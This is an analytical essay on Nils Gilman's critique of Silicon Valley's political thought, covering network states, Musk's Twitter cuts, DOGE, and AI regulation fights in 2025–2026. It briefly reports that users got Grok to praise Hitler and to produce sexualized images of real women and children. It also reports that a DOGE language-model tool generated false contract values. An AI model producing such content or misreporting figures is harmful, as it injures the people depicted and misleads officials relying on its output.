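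This charge is too strong if it means that these thinkers are silent about power. Gilman acknowledges that Yarvin's system has a ruler, but Srinivasan's also has a founder, and Thiel has thought hard about who should hold power inside companies and has a definite answer. *Zero to One* advises founders to distinguish between who owns a company, who runs it from day to day and who formally governs it, and recommends a board of three. According to his student Blake Masters's notes, Thiel told a class at Stanford in 2012 that a startup is basically structured as a monarchy.

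The stronger criticism is that founders would hold power with almost no accountability. A chief executive answers to shareholders, competitors, courts and regulators. Srinivasan and Yarvin would both keep competition, and Yarvin would also keep shareholders, but the courts would belong to the ruler's own state. The economist Paul Romer once promoted "charter cities", new settlements with business-friendly rules, but later lost much of his enthusiasm. Sobel and Grimmelmann report that he came to suspect that some people who say they want to get rid of government really want "a new government in which I get to be dictator".

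Romer suspects founders' motives, but even a well-intentioned founder would soon face the same difficulty. Farrell's example is Ross Ulbricht, the founder of Silk Road. His market operated outside the state but still needed someone to deal with blackmail. When a vendor threatened to publish other users' names and addresses, Ulbricht couldn't go to the police. Farrell says that he tried to have the vendor killed, and then several other people. The affair was probably a scam, and probably no one died. Ulbricht was never convicted of murder for hire, but the judge considered the evidence at sentencing.

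The law professors Sobel and Grimmelmann argue in their draft paper that such problems push every large online community towards bureaucracy, meaning a hierarchy of professional staff who apply written rules. They compare this to the way several unrelated kinds of crustacean have evolved into crabs. In Facebook's early days, a few young employees in Palo Alto decided what to remove, and one recalled being told to take down anything that "makes you feel bad in your gut". That works while moderators share the same instincts. As Facebook grew, it hired people in Hyderabad and elsewhere who didn't share them, so it had to write the rules down. By 2024 its parent company, Meta, reported about 40,000 people working on safety and security, including some 15,000 who reviewed content.

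Communities that disliked moderation also ended up with rules and people to enforce them. Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, promised in 2020 to allow whatever the First Amendment allows. Users tested the promise, and the company soon began removing legal posts that were vulgar, pornographic or abusive. Wikipedia started out fairly anarchic and developed an elaborate hierarchy. Most of these examples are public websites, which must keep out spam and often have advertisers to please, so they don't prove that a wealthy settlement of a few hundred people would do the same. But a network state large enough for diplomatic recognition would have far more to argue about than a website, including land, crime and children.

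Their argument supports Gilman's view that software can't abolish politics. It also makes a society with nobody in charge seem less likely, because officials tend to appear whether or not the theory allows for them. Srinivasan partly agrees. He describes a "libertarian cycle" in which a founder escapes a stifling company, succeeds, builds a bureaucracy to keep the new company stable and eventually drives out the next founder. His remedy is for somebody to leave again. That may work well for companies, but most people in a country are not founders and have to live under whatever the last founder built. A bureaucracy also doesn't make power accountable. Meta's reviewers work under detailed rules, but Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and the users have none.

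### Seven men and an industry

Some insiders reject Gilman's picture altogether. *Rewriting the Californian Ideology* (American Affairs, 2025), whose author identifies with tech, argues that tech no longer scorns public institutions, if it ever did. Technologists have campaigned in San Francisco's elections and founded think tanks in Washington that want government to build things faster. The article even describes the network state as a "grand civic experiment" rather than a flight from government. Calling it "civic" is generous, because one person founds the state and everyone else joins on his terms.

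The essay's survey evidence is more of a problem for Gilman. In 2017 the political scientists David Broockman and Neil Malhotra and the journalist Greg Ferenstein published a survey of technology founders and executives. Only 24 percent said they wanted a hands-off government, compared with 44 percent of Democrats and 63 percent of Republicans among the public. The founders and executives favoured higher taxes on the rich and universal health care, the opposite of what a plutocratic insurgent wants. But they disliked regulation and unions, and 82 percent thought it was too hard to fire workers.

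Opinion may have shifted since then, at least at the top. In *The Sunday Interview* (2026), an episode of the podcast Straight White American Jesus, the Stanford professor Adrian Daub attributes the Valley's apparent turn to the right to a small class of billionaires, including Thiel, Andreessen and Musk, rather than to the tech world as a whole. Morozov cites a 2023 study of political donations by 200,000 employees in 18 industries. It found that technology workers were more liberal than those in any other industry except arts and entertainment, and that the gap between them and their right-leaning bosses was among the widest. If most engineers disagree with Thiel, he can't be their organic intellectual, though he may still be one for the investors.

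The argument also depends on which thinkers Gilman chose. *Tech's Blind Spots*, in The Wilson Quarterly, describes Farrell's 2013 survey of "technology intellectuals", which discussed writers such as Clay Shirky, Rebecca MacKinnon and Nicholas Carr and placed most of the field between hard libertarianism and moderate liberalism. Gilman's list includes none of those three, and it also omits Alex Karp, the head of Palantir. Karp's book with Nicholas Zamiska, *The Technological Republic* (2025), aims to bring the Valley's values back into line with the nation's, according to Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy*. *Silicon Valley Goes To War*, a piece by Fang (2026) in *Noema*, the magazine Gilman helps to edit, covers the industry's embrace of military work, and people who sell weapons to the Pentagon are unlikely to want the American state to disappear.

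Gilman calls his list a "reasonable sampling" and admits that others might dispute it. It is a poor sample of opinion, but he could defend it on the grounds that the people on it are influential, since a billionaire's theory of government matters more than an engineer's if the billionaire can act on it. Thiel gave $15 million to support JD Vance's campaign for the Senate in 2022, and Vance became vice president three years later. Goertzel has had no comparable effect on American government. Gilman would also need to separate the influence of Thiel's ideas from that of his money, because a politician can take a donation without being influenced by the donor's ideas.

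## The argument from events: Twitter, DOGE and the regulation of AI

Gilman uses Elon Musk, who has written almost no political theory, to show what the Valley's ideas look like in practice. Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X. In January 2025 he took charge of DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, which Donald Trump set up on his first day back in office. Gilman sees the same "chainsaw approach" to institutions in both places. He thinks it rests on an implicit theory that AI-powered software can replace the rules, experts and safeguards that are removed, and that the technologists who recommended removing them will supply it. He says the result was instead misinformation, harassment and a loss of civic trust.

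The record bears him out on the demolition. It is much less clear about the AI.

### Twitter

Musk told the BBC in April 2023 that he had cut Twitter's staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. He also dissolved the outside council that advised the company on safety and dropped its rule against false claims about Covid. Ella Irwin, then head of trust and safety, told Reuters in December 2022 that Twitter was relying heavily on automation and doing without some manual reviews, which is roughly what Gilman describes.

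But the company later told Australia's online safety regulator that, between the takeover and the end of May 2023, it had cut its trust and safety engineers from 279 to 55 and its contract moderators by only about 12 percent. Anyone who planned to replace moderators with software would have kept the engineers. A shortage of money explains the pattern at least as well, since Musk's purchase had left the company with about $13 billion of debt and engineers are expensive.

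Part of the gap was filled, mostly by volunteers. In 2021 Twitter began testing Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections to misleading posts. An algorithm publishes a correction only when people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Kevin Kelly might recognize this as order emerging from a network. The system is slow, however, and most proposed notes never appear.

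The best-known study of what followed, by Daniel Hickey and colleagues in *PLOS One* in 2025, found that the weekly rate of hate speech in English was about 50 percent higher in the months after the purchase than before it. That supports Gilman on harassment, but the comparison can't show that the staff cuts caused the increase, because Musk was also letting banned users back in. The site kept running, although many former employees had predicted that it would break. Musk could fairly say that most of the people he dismissed weren't needed to keep it online, although the moderators had never been responsible for that.

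Gilman would find better evidence in Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built into X. It brought the promised AI to the platform but gave the remaining moderators more work. In July 2025 Grok posted praise of Hitler, and around the following New Year users got it to produce sexualized images of real women and of children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it, the British regulator opened an investigation, and X restricted the feature.

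### DOGE

The cuts in Washington were far larger. Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, reported in November 2025 that about 317,000 people had left federal employment that year and 68,000 had joined. Most of those who left did so voluntarily, many in return for several months' pay. DOGE shared responsibility for the cuts with the White House budget office. The US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, closed after the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, cancelled 83 percent of its programmes.

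Musk had talked of saving $2 trillion. DOGE's website eventually claimed about $214 billion, but much of that proved unsupported when checked. In August 2025, Politico examined $32.7 billion of claimed savings from cancelled contracts and estimated the real savings at closer to $1.4 billion. Total federal spending rose that fiscal year, from about $6.8 trillion to about $7 trillion, mainly because of benefits and interest payments that DOGE didn't control. Kupor told Reuters in November that DOGE no longer existed as a central body.

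DOGE's staff used AI. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, an engineer wrote a program that used a language model to identify contracts the department could do without. ProPublica found that the program processed only about the first 10,000 characters of each document and sometimes generated false contract values, so that a contract worth $35,000 could appear to be worth $34 million. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 on another tool, intended to help eliminate half of some 200,000 federal regulations.

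In both cases AI helped somebody decide what to remove, and nobody expected it to do the work afterwards. The Social Security Administration comes closer to Gilman's description. It set out to shrink its staff from 57,000 to 50,000 and put an automated agent on its national phone line. The agency reported shorter waits, although its measure left out time spent waiting for a call back. At USAID, no software could have handed out HIV drugs in Mozambique, and no one claimed it could. A study in *The Lancet* projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the aid cuts lasted. The number depends on what other donors do, but it gives some idea of the size of the vacuum the cuts would leave.

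Musk therefore seems to have dismantled institutions before anyone had a replacement ready, as Gilman argues. But Gilman is probably wrong that a theory about AI explains most of the dismantling, though he writes only that this "seems to be" the implicit theory.

Two cases under one man can't settle the matter. Musk brought the same temperament to both, and the same belief that most organizations employ too many people. DOGE also wasn't his alone. Slobodian told Democracy Now! in February 2025 that it brought together three pro-capitalist projects. In an essay published that month, he identified them as the cost-cutting culture shared by Wall Street and start-ups, the conservative think tanks that have opposed the New Deal for decades, and an online world of anarcho-capitalists who want the state to break down. A think tank that wants to abolish a government department doesn't need AI to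 do so, and only the anarcho-capitalist project is close to what Gilman is criticizing.

The Clinton administration also cut the federal workforce, by more than 400,000 jobs between 1993 and 2000, partly because the Cold War had ended. Al Gore, who led the effort, promised that computers would make government cheaper and friendlier. But the cuts took years, and Congress passed a law to pay for the departures. Gore and Musk both believed in technology but got very different results, which suggests that the belief matters less than whether anyone could make them slow down. Scott's condition for disaster, a state that can force its plan through, fits DOGE rather well in its first months, before the courts intervened.

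### Rebels or contractors

DOGE also raises a difficulty for the 2014 essay, in which the plutocratic insurgents don't want to take over the state, because by 2025 they were helping to run it. Musk had an office in the White House complex, and Morozov writes in The Ideas Letter that Andreessen played "hiring coach" for the new administration while Thiel placed his lieutenants throughout the government. The journalist Gil Duran told KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, that many of Musk's people stayed on after he left and that the investor David Sacks had become Trump's "crypto and AI czar".

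Slobodian had offered an explanation in a 2024 column for Project Syndicate, arguing that leading techno-libertarians oppose the state only until it starts to make them richer. In early 2017 Srinivasan, who had spent years attacking the FDA, deleted his entire Twitter history when he was in the running to lead the agency. Thiel hoped to escape politics in 2009, but in 2016 he spoke at the Republican convention. By then Palantir had grown large on government contracts. Andreessen's firm spends more on lobbying than other venture funds do, and it backs companies that sell to the Pentagon. Slobodian calls such people "techno-contractors".

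Slobodian doesn't attribute Thiel's change of mind about the state entirely to greed. In a 2020 preface to *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1990s book about escaping the state, Thiel wrote that the book had failed to predict the rise of China and the advances in AI. Slobodian infers that Silicon Valley came to believe it needed a cooperative state, one willing to hand over its citizens' data, to win in technology. On this account, Thiel changed his mind in response to China and AI, though the change was also profitable.

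Slobodian's examples show that these men will work with the state, but a contractor can still be an insurgent. Somebody who sells rockets to NASA wants it to have a large budget, but may also want less money to go to the tax office and safety inspectors. Much of what happened in 2025 seems to fit this pattern. The Internal Revenue Service's staff fell by about a quarter in the first half of the year, from 102,113 to 75,702, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate. Musk posted "CFPB RIP" about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shortly after X announced a payments service that the bureau might have supervised. Meanwhile, the government expanded immigration enforcement, using Palantir's software.

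DOGE's actions at the tax office are the best support for Gilman in its record, but he doesn't mention them. He writes that Musk's people are "hell-bent" on destroying any institution of social care or risk-sharing that might take some of their money. That description fits foreign aid poorly, since aid was around 1 percent of the federal budget and hardly threatened anyone's fortune.

Gilman had already partly answered Slobodian by admitting that insurgency and kleptocracy can overlap, a point he repeated when he revisited the essay in 2025. But a theory that allows for both can fit almost anything a rich man does in government. To be worth testing, it would have to predict which agencies shrink. The obvious prediction is that agencies that tax and regulate the insiders shrink while those that buy from them grow. The cuts to the tax office fit this prediction, but the cuts to USAID don't.

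Slobodian has since moved towards a different account. In a conversation hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, he and the writer Ben Tarnoff argue that Musk gains leverage over governments by building infrastructure that meets real public needs. When Musk and Trump fell out in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's contracts, and Musk replied that he would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts to the space station. He withdrew the threat within hours. Neither man could easily do without the other, and the words "insurgent" and "contractor" don't describe that mutual dependence very well.

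Anthropic, the AI company, is a possible exception to Slobodian's rule. It already sold its models to the Pentagon when it asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused and labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March 2026, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, but in September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under another law, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Having the government as a client evidently didn't make Anthropic obedient. But Anthropic had never been against the state, so it had no principled opposition to abandon. Its stand also raises Gilman's question about who decides, since a private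 company had chosen the limits it wanted to place on the military.

### What Gilman has said about AI

Gilman's longest treatment of AI is a history of how people have imagined it. He wrote it in 2020 with the technology researcher Maya Indira Ganesh, and the Berggruen Institute published it as *Making Sense of the Unknown*. Gilman and Ganesh begin with films in which a machine turns on its master, like HAL in *2001*, or secretly carries on relationships with thousands of other people, like Samantha in *Her*. They contrast these with a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan, then poet in residence at Caltech, who imagined deer strolling past computers in a "cybernetic forest" where "machines of loving grace" watch over everyone.

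Gilman and Ganesh point out that policymakers draw on stories about AI when they consider how to regulate the industry, and that the choice of story can affect the rules. A policymaker who thinks of HAL will want a way to switch the machine off, but one who thinks of a faulty car will want to know whom to sue. Gilman and Ganesh want people to notice the metaphors they use and so reimagine their relationship to technology, though neither writer recommends a particular metaphor.

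The old images are still in use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the title of his hopeful 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* from Brautigan. In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) complain that the press and lawmakers now weigh an AI apocalypse against an AI utopia, which is roughly the contrast between HAL and Brautigan's poem. They consider the apocalypse spurious and the reckless building of data centres a bigger threat. Because a danger may resemble a film and still be real, a history of metaphors can't settle that disagreement.

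Gilman has apparently said little about how to regulate AI companies. His 2026 newsletter post *The Duopoly of Doom* opens with the political theorist David Runciman's observation that doom, once the concern of prophets, is now a regular part of secular thought. In an interview with the magazine *Tank*, Gilman imagines AI learning to "zap" animal viruses before they infect people, and jokes that enough such technological rescues would make his own ideas about planetary government obsolete, though he clearly doesn't expect them.

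Gilman's one concrete proposal for AI law would limit the government. In November 2025 he argued in the New York Times for a legal privilege covering conversations with chatbots, like the one that covers conversations with a lawyer. He explained on Bluesky that people now use these systems as "legal, psychological, and spiritual confidants", and that the state shouldn't have access to such thoughts "willy nilly". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had called for something like "AI privilege" five months earlier, after a court ordered his company to preserve users' chats. Gilman's reasons are those of a civil libertarian, and his agreement with Altman doesn't count against him. His proposal shows that distrusting technologists hasn't led him to trust the state with everything.

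### The moratorium and the calls for regulation

Anything further about AI regulation is inference. Gilman's account of Silicon Valley's outlook implies that its leaders will resist public rules for AI, trust technical fixes instead, and be vague about who is responsible for failures.

The attempt to stop American states from regulating AI closely fits Gilman's critique. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which would have suspended existing laws and blocked new ones. The idea came from the "Tech Right", according to American Affairs' *Beyond Safetyism* (2025), and it exposed the mutual suspicion between techno-libertarians and social conservatives in Trump's coalition. Congress had no federal rules ready to replace the state laws. Gilman's complaint about X, that Musk was "removing human governance without a clear,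 accountable replacement", would apply equally to the moratorium, although he doesn't seem to have made the connection.

The Senate struck out the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. Marsha Blackburn, a conservative from Tennessee, led the effort to remove it, partly to protect her state's law against imitating musicians' voices. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief sponsor, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed. In November Republicans tried again through the annual defence bill, as LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) records, and failed again. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

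Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. They add that the label "AI legislation" covers matters as different as deepfakes and rogue systems, so the total is a poor guide to how heavily anyone is regulated. By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. None had become law, and none would override stronger state rules, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026).

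Technology leaders were never united on AI regulation. Andreessen's firm fought SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, in 2024, and later put money into a political fund that opposes candidates who favour strict AI laws. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium in June 2025, calling it too blunt. Musk, whom Gilman treats as putting the Valley's theory into practice, supported SB 1047 a few months before he went to Washington to dismantle regulators. He may have sincerely feared AI, or he may have wanted to slow his competitors. Either motive would have given him a reason to support the bill.

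More exceptions appeared in September 2026, when Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier". Krugman (2026), in *The MAGA Plot(s) to Destroy Humanity*, quotes him as saying that the most effective way to do this is regulation that "targets all US frontier AI companies", including the unwilling ones. Altman and Musk supported him. The climate campaigner McKibben (2026), in *The Two Horsemen, Riding in Formation*, says that nothing like this has happened in forty years of the climate fight. He gives much of the credit to people who had resisted data centres in their towns over the past year.

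A defender of Gilman's critique could cite *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (Stoller, 2026). Stoller, who writes about monopoly, thinks the more immediate danger is letting the people who build AI decide how the public governs it. Executives who ask for rules may hope to write them, and a costly licensing system would suit companies that can already afford it. This suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't prove the critique. If resisting regulation and requesting it both confirm the critique, it predicts nothing about regulation.

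Executives' actions on particular bills are more informative. Altman asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models, but in May 2025 he told senators that making companies get approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, now in Congress, would require that approval. Whether Altman supports it will be better evidence of what he wants than his endorsement of a slowdown.
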